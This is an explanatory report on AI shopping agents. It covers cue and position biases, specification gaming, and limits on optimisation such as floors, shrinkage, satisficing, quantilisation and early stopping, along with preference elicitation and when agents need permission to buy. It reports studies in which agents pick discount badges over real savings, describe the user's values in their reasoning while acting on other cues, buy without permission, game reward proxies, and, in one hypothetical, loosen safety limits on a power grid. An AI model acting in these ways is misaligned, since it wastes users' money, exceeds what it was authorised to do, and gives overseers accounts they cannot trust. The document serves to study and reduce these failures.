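Each trial offered two products with the same specifications and ratings, but one had an extra sentence in its description. The premium rose in eight steps from 0 to 26%. The researchers used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, with 24 trials for each pair at each price. The product with the extra sentence appeared first in exactly half of these trials. The main audit included 113,472 trials across seven models.

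At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six cues. But the cues were equivalent to price differences ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $28 on a $130 pair of headphones. Testing only at equal prices would have made the weakest cue look as powerful as the strongest.

The results also differed greatly between models. These are the price-equivalents for headphones:

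| Type of cue | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim of popularity | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Expert endorsement | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Favourable framing of a fact | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Low stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

A cue's price-equivalent depends on both how strongly the cue affects the model and how sensitive the model is to price. Claude Sonnet usually chose the product with an expert endorsement when prices were equal, but a small premium was enough to change its choice. Nova Micro, a small model from Amazon, kept choosing some products with cues when they cost more than twice as much. But when two identical products had no cues and differed in price by 10%, it still chose the more expensive one 44% of the time, so its main problem was that it hardly responded to price. Designers should therefore always include a test without cues.

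The audit also measured the effect of listing a product first. GPT-4o chose the first option in 56% of trials, and in about 65% when the cue was weak. For models that respond strongly to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, but for GPT-4o mini it was worth 14%. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option about 97% of the time. Such a model will choose each product about half the time and appear indifferent if the two orders are equally common, but it will appear to respond strongly to price if the cheaper offer always comes first.

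These values are much smaller than those in ACES, where placement in the top row offset a 91% price rise for GPT-4.1. Some of the gap may come from the different models and layouts. The products in ACES also differed in many ways, which made a higher price easier to justify. In the audit, price was almost the only real difference, so it had more influence. A designer should therefore test cues on both identical and dissimilar products.

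The exact percentages mean little because they vary with the wording of the request and the product. Rewording the request moved the price-equivalents of strong cues by up to about eight percentage points. For the strong claim of popularity, results ranged from 10% to more than 26% across individual pairs of headphones. A designer is therefore likely to learn more from testing more products than from repeating trials with the same few.

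A text-only audit could also miss differences between types of system. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Most of the cues had little effect on Jev's choices, but the strongest claims of popularity had a price-equivalent of 15.4%.

### A discount badge in place of a low price

A cue is most harmful when the agent treats it as what the user asked for. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) built copies of six kinds of website and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight. Some instructions included one of twelve values or preferences, such as frugality or vegan food. The study produced 427 valid runs. In six of the tasks, some offers had a promotional badge marking a discount, deal or best-seller.

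When asked to buy headphones for a user who valued frugality, the agents consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without one cost less. One agent cited the discount as part of the reason a pair reduced from $107.99 to $89.99 was good value, though a discounted pair can still be expensive.

Agents with no instruction about values bought cheap headphones, priced on average at about the 9th percentile of those available. There were only 55 such runs across all 14 tasks, or about four per task, which is too few to conclude that mentioning frugality made the choices worse. The result does suggest that the agents could find a low price.

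Searches were also shorter on tasks with promotional badges. With value instructions, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on these tasks and 5.9 on the others. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap, since only some had badges, but the effect remained when the researchers controlled for task type. Longer runs were more likely to match the user's stated values, but this is only a correlation, so forcing an agent to take more steps might not improve its choices.

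Agents often named the user's value correctly in their written reasoning, then acted on something else. For example, an agent with instructions about sustainability discussed the environment before choosing an item with a larger discount. A reviewer who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the instructions had worked.

### Telling three failures apart

A purchase that disappoints the user can have three causes. The objective may leave out something the user cares about. The agent may pursue the right objective badly, for instance by misreading a price. Or the agent may follow a cue in place of the objective, as it did when it chose by discount badge rather than by low price. We can't tell from a single purchase which cause is responsible, because all three can lead the agent to buy the same bad charger.

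A designer can separate them with two chargers, one at $20 and one at $24, in three versions of the shop:

- In the plain version, the chargers are identical except for price, and neither has a badge.
- In the badge version, the $24 charger gets a discount badge, but the prices stay the same and are both visible.
- In the warranty version, the $24 charger has no badge but comes with a much longer warranty, for which this user would gladly pay $4.

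The user would want the $20 charger in the plain and badge versions and the $24 one in the warranty version. These invented results show how often agents with each fault might buy the $20 charger:

| Fault | Plain | Badge on the $24 charger | Longer warranty on the $24 charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Right objective, badly executed | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Cue in place of the objective | 99% | 40% | 1% |

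The agent with the wrong objective behaves consistently and fails only when the omitted attribute matters. To confirm this, the designer can add the warranty to the objective and run the agent again. If it now buys the $24 charger, it could already use the warranty information but hadn't been instructed to. If it still buys the $20 one, it may have failed to read the warranty or to give it enough weight.

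An agent that executes poorly makes errors in every version of the test. To check whether it is overlooking small differences, the designer can widen the price gap between the chargers to $10. In ACES, mistakes generally became rarer as differences grew, as one would expect if agents overlook small differences. An agent that still buys the more expensive charger a fifth of the time probably has another problem, such as always favouring one position.

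A cue causes errors only when it points to the worse offer. Testing this requires a cue that adds no information. A discount badge is suitable because both prices are visible, whereas a claim that thousands of people bought a charger might be real evidence of quality. Buecheler and colleagues similarly distinguish cues that carry information from those that only reword a fact the agent already has, so they do not treat a high price-equivalent as proof of an irrational bias.

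The designer should show each charger first in half of the runs and report the two orders separately. With 100 runs of one version, a result of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the patterns in the table. The designer should then repeat the test with several other products, including some whose differences matter more than $4.

A designer can use an agent's explanation to decide what to test next. When models in ACES missed the best offer, some had treated all the products as identical, some had recognised the best one but chosen another without giving a reason, and others gave a reason, such as that the lower price might be a display error. That suspicion would be unreasonable for a 1% discount but sensible for a charger at a fraction of its usual price. The designer can test this explanation by confirming the price at checkout and seeing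 whether the agent then accepts the offer.

Each fault has a different remedy. If the objective is wrong, the designer needs to add the missing attribute. If the agent executes poorly, having ordinary code compare the numbers often helps. If cues mislead the agent, the designer can remove badges and shuffle the offers before the agent sees them, though this also removes any real information the badges carried. After any of these changes, the designer needs to rerun all three versions, because fixing one fault can create another. In ACES, telling GPT-4.1 that the user was price sensitive nearly eliminated the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, but it also removed most of the weight the model gave to ratings.

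## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

A designer who knows that an objective leaves something out often can't add what is missing. Perhaps no listing reports how long a charger lasts, and the user may never have thought about it. The designer can still reduce the damage, without asking the user anything, by changing how the agent uses the measures it already has.

### Floors on attributes the score leaves out

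A floor is a hard constraint that sets a minimum for an attribute the score doesn't count. Among the four chargers compared earlier, a reliability floor that limits the risk of failure within a year to 10% leaves only C, at $22, and D, at $35, so the agent picks C because it is cheaper. The agent also picks C when it ranks by expected cost, but a floor doesn't require it to know what a failure would cost the user. Any limit from 8%, C's risk, to just under 25%, B's risk, would give the same result.

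A floor wastes money when the user could easily cope with a worse product. B is the better buy for someone with a spare charger, but the floor excludes it.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation pushes an omitted attribute down to its lower bound, and a floor raises that bound. For the power bank, any durability floor between 2 and 4 gives a true value of at least 6, compared with 4.25 without one, so a designer with only a rough idea of the right level can still prevent most of the loss. But a floor can't protect an attribute that the designer hasn't thought of.

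*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to text, maximising the helpfulness of a language model's answers while requiring a minimum level of harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method beat the best earlier method for combining several objectives by 22.3% on helpfulness and still met the harmlessness minimum.

An agent usually has to infer failure risk from reviews, returns or other customers' reports. A charger with no failures in 20 known purchases may seem to pass a 10% ceiling, but a charger with a true failure rate of almost 14% would produce the same record one time in twenty. Ruling out a 10% rate with 95% confidence takes 29 purchases without a failure. Showing that C, whose true rate is 8%, is below the ceiling would take about 500 purchases. An agent that demands this level of confidence will often reject C and spend $13 more on D.

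Demanding less proof lets in more bad chargers. If cheap chargers fail more often, the ones that pass by mistake will also tend to rank near the top on price. The designer should therefore demand more proof when a mistake could do more harm. For ordinary breakage, the agent can use its best estimate. If a fault could start a fire, the agent should reject any charger without good evidence of safety.

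### Correcting scores for noise

When evidence about an offer is thin, the agent can move its score towards the average for similar offers. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

corrected score = average + (score − average) × T / (T + E)

T is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of true value across offers, and E is the variance of the error in this offer's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that the corrected score equals the expected true value if true value and error are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero.

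Suppose chargers' true reliability averages 70 points, with a standard deviation of 10. One charger scores 95 based on a handful of reviews, with a typical error of 20 points. Another scores 85 based on hundreds of reviews, with a typical error of 5.

| Charger | Score | T / (T + E) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few reviews | 95 | 100 / 500 = 0.2 | 75 |
| Many reviews | 85 | 100 / 125 = 0.8 | 82 |

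The correction reverses the ranking. It also makes it harder for a good new product to get the sales it needs to build a record.

The formula works poorly when the errors don't follow a bell curve. In the earlier catalogue, where one listing in 200 was a $5 fake, the formula would shrink every listing's price advantage by the same proportion and leave the fakes at the top. An agent that accounted for how common fakes were would do better. Fewer than one genuine charger in three million would cost $5 or less, so the agent should treat a $5 listing as almost certainly fake.

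In the household-budget model, shrinkage prevents harmful drift if the agent starts with correct beliefs about how much goods vary in value and how large its own errors are. The plans that such an agent expects to be worth a given amount are truly worth that amount on average. A higher-ranked plan is therefore better on average, even among the highest-ranked plans.

An agent loses this protection if it misjudges the size of its own errors. If it assumes a σ of 1 when σ is really 3, it shrinks a 20-fold difference between two estimates to 4.5-fold, when it should shrink it to 1.35-fold. Much of the error remains, and the top-ranked plan may still be worse than the ones below it.

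Overestimating the errors is often safer, because the agent then divides the budget almost equally. For the household that should have spent $500, $300 and $200, splitting the $1,000 equally is as good as having $933 and planning it perfectly. The plan that left $10 for medicines is only as good as having $651 and planning it perfectly. But an equal split would waste far more if the list included dozens of optional goods.

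### Good-enough targets

An agent can also stop once it finds an acceptable offer, a strategy that Herbert Simon called satisficing. Suppose it checks listings in random order from the catalogue with fakes and buys the first charger that costs $37 or less. On average it checks six listings and gains the user $10.91 compared with a typical genuine charger, and it buys a fake 3% of the time. It gains the user more and buys fakes less often than an agent that takes the cheapest of 17 offers, which was the best result in the earlier table. Adding listings doesn't make this agent more selective, so its results would be the same in a catalogue of a million.

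The designer has to choose the target price carefully. With a target of $21, the agent would buy a fake 79% of the time, because so few genuine chargers are that cheap. Prices from past purchases that turned out well would be a sensible guide. The random order matters too, because in a list sorted by price, lowest first, the first acceptable offer is also the cheapest.

*New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a similar objection to satisficing in general. Maximising is often an effective way to reach a target, so an agent that only has to find something good enough might still build or use a maximiser. A shopping agent could do this just by using a shop's "lowest price first" button.

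The SatisfIA project, which produced the household-budget simulations, studies agents that aim for target levels instead of the highest score. Its paper *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) covers agents with such targets, or aspirations, on several criteria. Someone equipping a desk might want to spend $80 to $100 and wait three to five days. Many baskets would satisfy both, so the agent could choose among them on other grounds, such as how long each seller has been in business. The lower price limit also helps exclude offers too cheap to be genuine.

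"In expectation" means the agent only has to meet its targets on average. An agent that spends $60 half the time and $120 the other half averages $90, even though every basket falls outside the target range. A user who cares about each purchase therefore also needs a hard limit.

### Choosing at random from the best offers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisation, a method with a mathematical guarantee. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each ordinary action, such as how often human shoppers buy each product. A quantiliser ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

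If q is 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose some actions have hidden costs that the proxy ignores. The contribution of each to the expected cost can then grow at most tenfold, so

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution

With the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilising is the best strategy that stays within this limit.

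In the catalogue with fakes, a fake $5 charger looks $40 better than an average genuine one but is $30 worse, so its hidden cost is $70. A randomly chosen listing has an expected hidden cost of $0.35. Choosing at random from the cheapest 10% can raise this at most tenfold, to $3.50, and here it does because all the fakes are in the cheapest 10%.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of buying a fake | Average gain with fakes | Average gain if every listing is genuine |
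|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the cheapest 50% | 1% | $6.05 | $6.38 |
| At random from the cheapest 10% | 5% | $12.00 | $14.04 |
| At random from the cheapest 5% | 10% | $12.15 | $16.50 |
| At random from the cheapest 1% | 50% | −$3.44 | $21.32 |
| The cheapest of 1,000 | 99% | −$29.63 | $25.93 |

The last column shows how much this caution costs the user if every listing is genuine. An agent that chooses from the cheapest 10% pays about $12 more per charger than one that takes the cheapest of 1,000 listings.

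Quantilising may also weaken the incentives that distorted Pricewatch, where a shop's sales depended strongly on its rank. If agents picked at random from the ten cheapest offers, a seller in that group would gain nothing by worsening its terms to reach first place, though the seller in eleventh place would still have a strong reason to get into the top ten.

The guarantee weakens as the share of bad options in the base distribution grows. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the choice is very likely safe. Someone still has to supply a base distribution with few bad options. A catalogue is a poor choice because a dishonest seller can add thousands of listings to it. Past purchases that satisfied their buyers would be harder to manipulate.

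Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee also requires a limit on hidden benefits. Without one, the base distribution might look harmless only because a few excellent purchases make up for some terrible ones, and a quantiliser might drop the excellent purchases and keep the terrible ones. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden losses are limited, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee. If only the losses are limited, either copying or full optimisation has the best guarantee. When the worst possible loss is small, as with a pack of envelopes, the agent may as well take the best-scoring offer.

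Copying the base distribution can also be better when scores barely differ. As *when to use quantilization* explains, an agent that departs from the base distribution when the proxy is flat risks a loss with no possible gain. This would apply to a charger whose price differs by only a few cents between shops.

Carey tested quantilisers on a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Agents that fully optimised the proxy scored well on it but performed badly at the real task. In pinball, for example, the agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilisers beat these agents in all three tasks. Compared with agents that imitated human players, a quantiliser did substantially better with the hopping robot, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

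MIRI notes that quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games, and a sequence of purchases can create a similar problem. If an agent builds a computer by choosing eight parts one after another, each from the top 10% of options, a particular combination can become 100 million times as likely as in the base distribution. The guarantee is then useless against a fault that arises only when certain parts are combined. The agent can keep the limit at ten times by ranking complete computers and quantilising once.

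### Stopping early

AI developers face a similar problem when they train language models. Many use a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and optimise a language model's answers against that prediction. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues studied this process using a large reward model in place of the human, and trained smaller ones on its choices to serve as proxies. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the true score, given by the large model, first rose and then fell.

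When they picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, the gain in true score followed this formula:

gain = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain is largest when d is α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. If the best n were 100, an agent that compared 1,000 answers would keep 92% of the largest gain, and the gain would not disappear until about five million. In the catalogue with fakes, by contrast, the best number was 17 and almost nothing was left by 100. A designer therefore can't assume that going somewhat past the peak will do little harm.

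Gao and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. In their experiments, this had the same effect as stopping training early. The true score settled sooner but was no higher for the same amount of change in the model.

Later work found that a flawed proxy doesn't always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting harder on it does no harm.

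*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for methods such as taking the best of n, the true score has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, either a peak or a trough. If there is a peak, a developer can locate it with a one-time calibration on examples with both a proxy score and a true score. For a shopping agent, these could be test purchases that someone has inspected.

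A softer rule gives higher-scoring answers a greater chance of being picked, but doesn't always pick the top one. In one experiment, the proxy was misleading only for the 5% of answers it scored highest. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, the true score under the softer rule was about 10% higher than under always picking the top answer.

More feedback allows harder optimisation, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain in true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%. Their theory implies that developers should allow more optimisation as they collect more data. A new shopping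 agent should therefore search narrowly at first and widen its search as feedback comes in.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues offer a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward during training. They studied agents in small simulated worlds that learned through reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to earn rewards. In 19.3% of their experiments, optimising the proxy more strongly eventually reduced the true reward.

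Karwowski and colleagues' rule is based on how much proxy reward the agent gains for each unit of change in its behaviour, which usually falls as training continues. Training stops once this gain is so small that, given the difference between the proxy and the true reward, further training could reduce the true reward. They prove that the rule prevents this decline if the developer knows the largest possible difference between the two rewards. It did so in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developer underestimates the difference, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

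The proof doesn't cover choosing from a list of products, but a shopping agent could use the same idea by requiring larger savings for less familiar offers. It might switch to another authorised seller of the same charger to save $1, but require a saving of $10 before switching to a brand it has no information about.

### Trying less hard or knowing the user better

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that a general limit on optimisation adds too little safety for the performance lost. Such a limit restricts everything an agent plans and does, including the useful parts, so it greatly reduces performance. A critic could add that a capable agent should instead learn what its user values and then pursue it as hard as it can.

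The household-budget model partly supports this view, because an agent with correct beliefs about its own errors needs no limit. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent can have such beliefs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that for very capable agents in complex settings, designers can fix any fault once they know about it, but can't list all possible faults in advance. In its example, an agent that manages software for an electricity grid aims to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them.

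An agent buying groceries has far fewer ways to go wrong, so it will often do better to learn more about the user than to search less. But even an agent that knew exactly how much its user cared about safety could still buy the $5 fake if it believed the seller's description. A floor, a price target or a quantiliser gives some protection against mistakes about both the product and the user.

The designer can also avoid much of this drawback by limiting the agent only where its measures are unreliable. When forty verified dealers sell the same hinge on the same terms, the agent can take the lowest landed price. For an unfamiliar kind of product, it could apply a safety floor and then choose from the best 10%, until there have been enough purchases to judge how reliable its scores are.

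*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges that limiting an agent also limits the value it can produce. As a possible alternative, it suggests updating the objective while the agent works, partly by having the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Each question from a shopping agent would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save the user.

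## Finding out what the user wants and when to ask before buying

An agent that asks its user too little has to guess what matters to them. The payments company Visa (November 2026) tested how well agents find this out. It sent 22 AI models on 15 shopping trips each, for goods such as televisions, laptops and personal-care appliances, and repeated every trip three times. Of all the runs, 57.2% passed. The two best agents, built on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, passed 82.2% of theirs, and the worst passed 28.9%.

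In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), the shopper was another AI agent. It had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. The rest were hidden preferences, requirements that a user has but hasn't told the shopping agent. One shopper asked for a television and mentioned only a brand that a relative had recommended and a membership with a supplier. The shopping agent had to draw out the budget, the video formats the set should support and its gaming requirements. Other needs in the television trips included a 30-day return period.

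To pass, an agent had to discover every need and make the right decision, which could mean buying nothing. An agent that chose a suitable television without asking about the games console failed, so the pass rate understates how often the shopper would have been satisfied. This rule also helps explain why the five models that discovered the most needs passed 70.2% of their runs, while the five that discovered the fewest passed 44.4%.

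The agents were inconsistent. They passed all three attempts at a trip only 34.2% of the time, and an agent that passed one attempt had about a 60% chance of passing the other two. More than half of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, so in about 23% of all runs the agent bought something after missing a need or choosing a product that didn't meet one.

Visa has a commercial interest in the subject because it wants mass adoption of shopping by AI agents. Such transactions are still few, as Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*. A failure rate of 43% could discourage adoption, but it could also help Visa sell its products meant to make AI shopping more trustworthy. The test covers only finding and choosing a product, though Visa plans to add checkout and payment.

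### Why updating the objective can help

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimising an incomplete proxy can ruin true value if the proxy never changes. They also study a person who checks the results at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. Each new proxy covers the attributes where extra resources currently add the most true value. They prove that, close enough to the current state, any gain in this proxy also raises true value, provided the agent wastes nothing, so the person updates the proxy before the agent moves too far.

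For example, the best plan for the household with $1,000 to spend was $500 for food, $300 for toiletries and $200 for medicines. Suppose it now spends $650 on food, $300 on toiletries and $50 on medicines, and the agent can move $50 to only one category in each round. The last two columns give the budget that would be equally good if the household spent it perfectly.

| Round | Category to increase | Food, toiletries, medicines | Equivalent budget | If the agent always increases medicines |
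|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $650, $300, $50 | $864 | $864 |
| 1 | Medicines | $650, $250, $100 | $940 | $940 |
| 2 | Medicines | $650, $200, $150 | $953 | $953 |
| 3 | Toiletries | $600, $250, $150 | $979 | $926 |
| 4 | Medicines | $550, $250, $200 | $993 | $857 |
| 5 | Toiletries | $500, $300, $200 | $1,000 | $722 |

The agent reaches the best plan when its instruction is updated, but with a fixed instruction it keeps taking money from toiletries, and by the fourth round the household is worse off than at the start.

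The guarantee depends on the agent taking small steps. If it had taken the $50 in the third round from medicines instead of food, the household would have dropped back to $940. The agent also has to be efficient. An inefficient one could sacrifice a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe response to the worst such agent is to switch it off immediately. The person has to know which attributes matter most at each point, and the agent must not hinder changes to its objective.

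Buying a single product is one large step that the user may be unable to undo. For a charger or a television, the agent therefore has to update its understanding of what the user wants before checkout, while the user can still look at the leading offers and say what is missing.

### Preferences the user hasn't formed yet

Some preferences are harder to discover than others. *ACCORD* (August 2026), a benchmark, distinguishes four kinds and tests them with simulated users, including in 100 shopping tasks in the WebShop store. One task is to buy protein powder for someone on a plant-based diet. The scores measure how fully five models satisfied each kind of preference in the shopping tasks they completed, with 1 meaning completely.

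| Kind of preference | Example | What the agent has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | Gluten-free | Ask about it | 0.71–0.80 |
| Soft | Free of genetically modified ingredients, but the user would compromise | Find out how flexible the user is | 0.87–0.93 |
| Unachievable | Strawberry flavour, which is unavailable | Report the problem and agree on vanilla | 0.61–0.82 |
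| Triggered | A 19-serving tub, which the user wants only after hearing of it | Mention it | 0.09–0.23 |

The scores for soft preferences are high partly because a product that fails to meet one still earns some credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models, completed 93% of the shopping tasks but satisfied every preference in at most 29% of them. All five models now have successors.

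The models scored far lower on triggered preferences than on any other kind, although the shopping tasks contained only about 35 of them, so the exact scores are uncertain. In a second set of tasks, on travel booking, the same models scored between 0.38 and 0.66 on triggered preferences, and three of the five scored slightly lower on unachievable ones. Agents booking travel chose from about 14 options for each booking, compared with more than a million products in the shop, so they may have been more likely to come across the relevant feature and mention it.

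Telling the models to ask more did not solve the problem. In one version of the test, they had to decide before every step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user. The GPT and Claude models behaved much as before. Llama 3.1, a weaker model, sent more than twice as many messages in the shopping tasks it completed, but ran out of turns more often. Its completion rate fell from 72% to 56% on shopping tasks and from 96% to 23% on travel tasks.

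The timing of questions matters less than one might expect. In *EComAgentBench*, some models searched extensively and asked the user questions in only 10% to 20% of tasks, usually late. The GPT models asked almost immediately. They nearly always finished their tasks, while the models that searched extensively sometimes ran out of steps, but the GPT models did no better on hidden requirements. Almost every model read the user's profile, so the main difficulty was using the information in it.

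To uncover a triggered preference, an agent has to show the user a difference between offers, because asking "Anything else?" won't reveal it. For the laptop charger, the agent could have told the user that the $17 model had a 14-day return window and no evidence of how long it lasts, and that a sturdier one cost $28. The user, who had not thought about durability, would probably have chosen the sturdier one.

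The simulated users may make preferences look harder to discover than they are. They reveal a triggered preference only if the agent mentions that specific feature, whereas a person might notice the feature in a photograph. The benchmark also doesn't measure frustration, so an agent isn't penalised for annoying questions until it runs out of turns.

### When a good match still needs permission

Even an agent that knows what its user likes may not have permission to buy it. The auto-purchase line is the boundary between purchases a user would let the agent make alone and those it must confirm first. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, examine four factors that could affect it, apart from how well the product suits the user:

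- evidence, meaning whether the product information resolves the user's main concern, such as whether a shoe is wide enough
- reversibility, or whether the user can return the product or cancel the booking
- relative price, compared with the most the user would let the agent spend on that kind of product
- urgency, such as low stock

Shimizu and colleagues built ten clothing scenarios and five hotel scenarios around concerns in real customer reviews. Each began with a favourable case, in which a suitable product had good evidence, a normal price and a return option. They then changed one factor, or sometimes several, while keeping the product and request the same, which produced 270 cases. Fifteen people imagined themselves as the customer and chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, buy after confirming with them, or buy automatically.

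Even in the favourable case, people refused to let the agent buy automatically in 59% of the judgments. In most of these, they wanted the agent to confirm with them first. An agent that buys whenever everything looks good would therefore overstep many people's limits.

Sixteen models were then tested on the same cases, with instructions that ranged from buying only when certain to "just buy the best match". Under the most cautious wording, practically all of them refused to buy on weak evidence. Under the most permissive, they still refused in an average of 60% of the clothing cases, but some models nearly always held back, while smaller ones, such as GPT-5-mini, almost never did. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had already recorded that evidence as missing or conflicting.

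The models almost never bought above the spending limit, but they bought 89% of products described as a poor match for the customer's taste. Under permissive instructions, they paid little attention to how close the price came to the limit and mostly ignored that a sale was final. A low-stock notice under these instructions also made them 12 percentage points more likely to buy on weak evidence, whereas people became more cautious in that situation.

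Without personal rules, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where a person had withheld permission. They chose the middle option, asking for confirmation, in about 4% of cases, while people chose it in about half.

### Learning one person's line

The fifteen people often disagreed, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shimizu and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model on each person's own judgments. After training on 30 to 40 judgments, the model correctly predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in a median of 79% of new cases (range 61% to 93%). These personal models predicted better than the best combination of AI model and instruction.

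People allowed automatic purchase in about 25% of clothing judgments and 50% of hotel ones, so a rule of never buying automatically would have been right roughly 75% and 50% of the time. In a separate comparison, the learned line was right 86% of the time for clothing and 81% for hotels, which is a clear improvement on that rule for hotels and a smaller one for clothing.

Buying without permission and asking unnecessarily also have different consequences. People had permitted only about 65% of the purchases that an agent using the learned line would have made automatically. A designer who finds that too low can require a higher predicted probability of permission before the agent buys, but the agent will then ask more questions.

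A line learned for one kind of purchase may be useless for another. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on either clothing or hotels was right at least 83% of the time in the domain it was trained on. In the other domain, it predicted the person's choice among the three options only 31% to 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

The participants came from the researchers' professional and academic network, role-played other customers, and risked no money. Two were authors, though excluding them did not change the main conclusions. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some apparent differences between people may come from inconsistent answers or confusion about the scenario. However, a person's other answers predict their choices, which suggests that at least part of the difference is real. The cases also presented the evidence, price and return terms neatly, while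 a real agent would have to find them on a shop's pages.

### The cost of asking too often

Asking before every purchase is the simplest way to respect each user's limits, but people who have to approve everything may stop checking. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent and set most of them to "ask". When the agent asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original request, so a confirmation screen can record consent without providing much protection.

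Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the user could notice. Let p be the chance that an offer is wrong for the user, G the gain from a suitable purchase and L the loss from an unsuitable one. If the agent asks, the user spots a problem with probability d, and the interruption costs c. Assuming that the user approves every suitable offer, the expected values are

buying: (1 − p)G − pL

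asking: (1 − p)G − p(1 − d)L − c

declining: 0

Asking beats buying when p × d × L is greater than c. In these invented cases, G is $10 and c is $1:

| Offer | p | L | d | Buy | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar, returnable charger | 2% | $12 | 80% | $9.56 | $8.75 | Buy |
| A new model on final sale | 15% | $30 | 80% | $4.00 | $6.60 | Ask |
| A charger that might start a fire | 10% | $500 | 10% | −$41 | −$37 | Decline |

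In the last case, the user can't see the danger and would probably approve, so a question barely helps. In the second case, if frequent requests have taught the user to approve without reading and d falls to 20%, asking is worth $3.90, slightly less than buying without asking. The agent keeps its questions useful by saving them for purchases where the answer matters.

To decide when the agent should ask, Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model check before each purchase. It checked only whether the product information resolved the customer's concern. If it didn't, the agent had to confirm with the customer. Under the most permissive instruction, this stopped every purchase on weak evidence with 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had confirmed every purchase. The shopping models' own assessments of the evidence would have caught only 60% of these purchases. The check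 does not cover price or return terms, and it has not been tried on live shops.

They also gave each agent a short list of one person's rules, such as "confirm first when non-returnable". Purchases without permission fell by an average of 35 percentage points, but the agents also missed 36% of the purchases the person would have let them make, up from 15%. The researchers took the list from the same judgments they used to score the agents, so the result shows how well agents follow a person's rules, not how well those rules predict that person's future choices.

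### Deciding whether to buy, ask or decline

The evidence supports a procedure like this one:

1. Before searching, the agent asks only for facts that it can't look up and that would rule offers out, such as the laptop model or the deadline.
2. It removes every offer that breaks a hard constraint. If none remains, it tells the user which constraint caused this and suggests the nearest alternatives. It doesn't relax a limit by itself.
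3. It compares the leading offers. If they differ on something the user hasn't mentioned, and the answer could change the choice, it shows two contrasting offers and asks.
4. A separate check establishes whether the evidence resolves the user's main concern. If it doesn't, the agent looks for more. If good evidence is still missing and a fault could injure someone, the agent declines, even if the user would approve.
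5. It confirms first if the sale is final, the seller has no record, the price is unusual for this user, or the user's earlier answers suggest that they would want to decide.
6. Otherwise it buys, and tells the user how to cancel or return the product.

The agent should not skip a step just because stock is low. If it has no time to ask about a doubtful offer, it should normally let the offer go, unless missing it would be worse for the user than a bad purchase.

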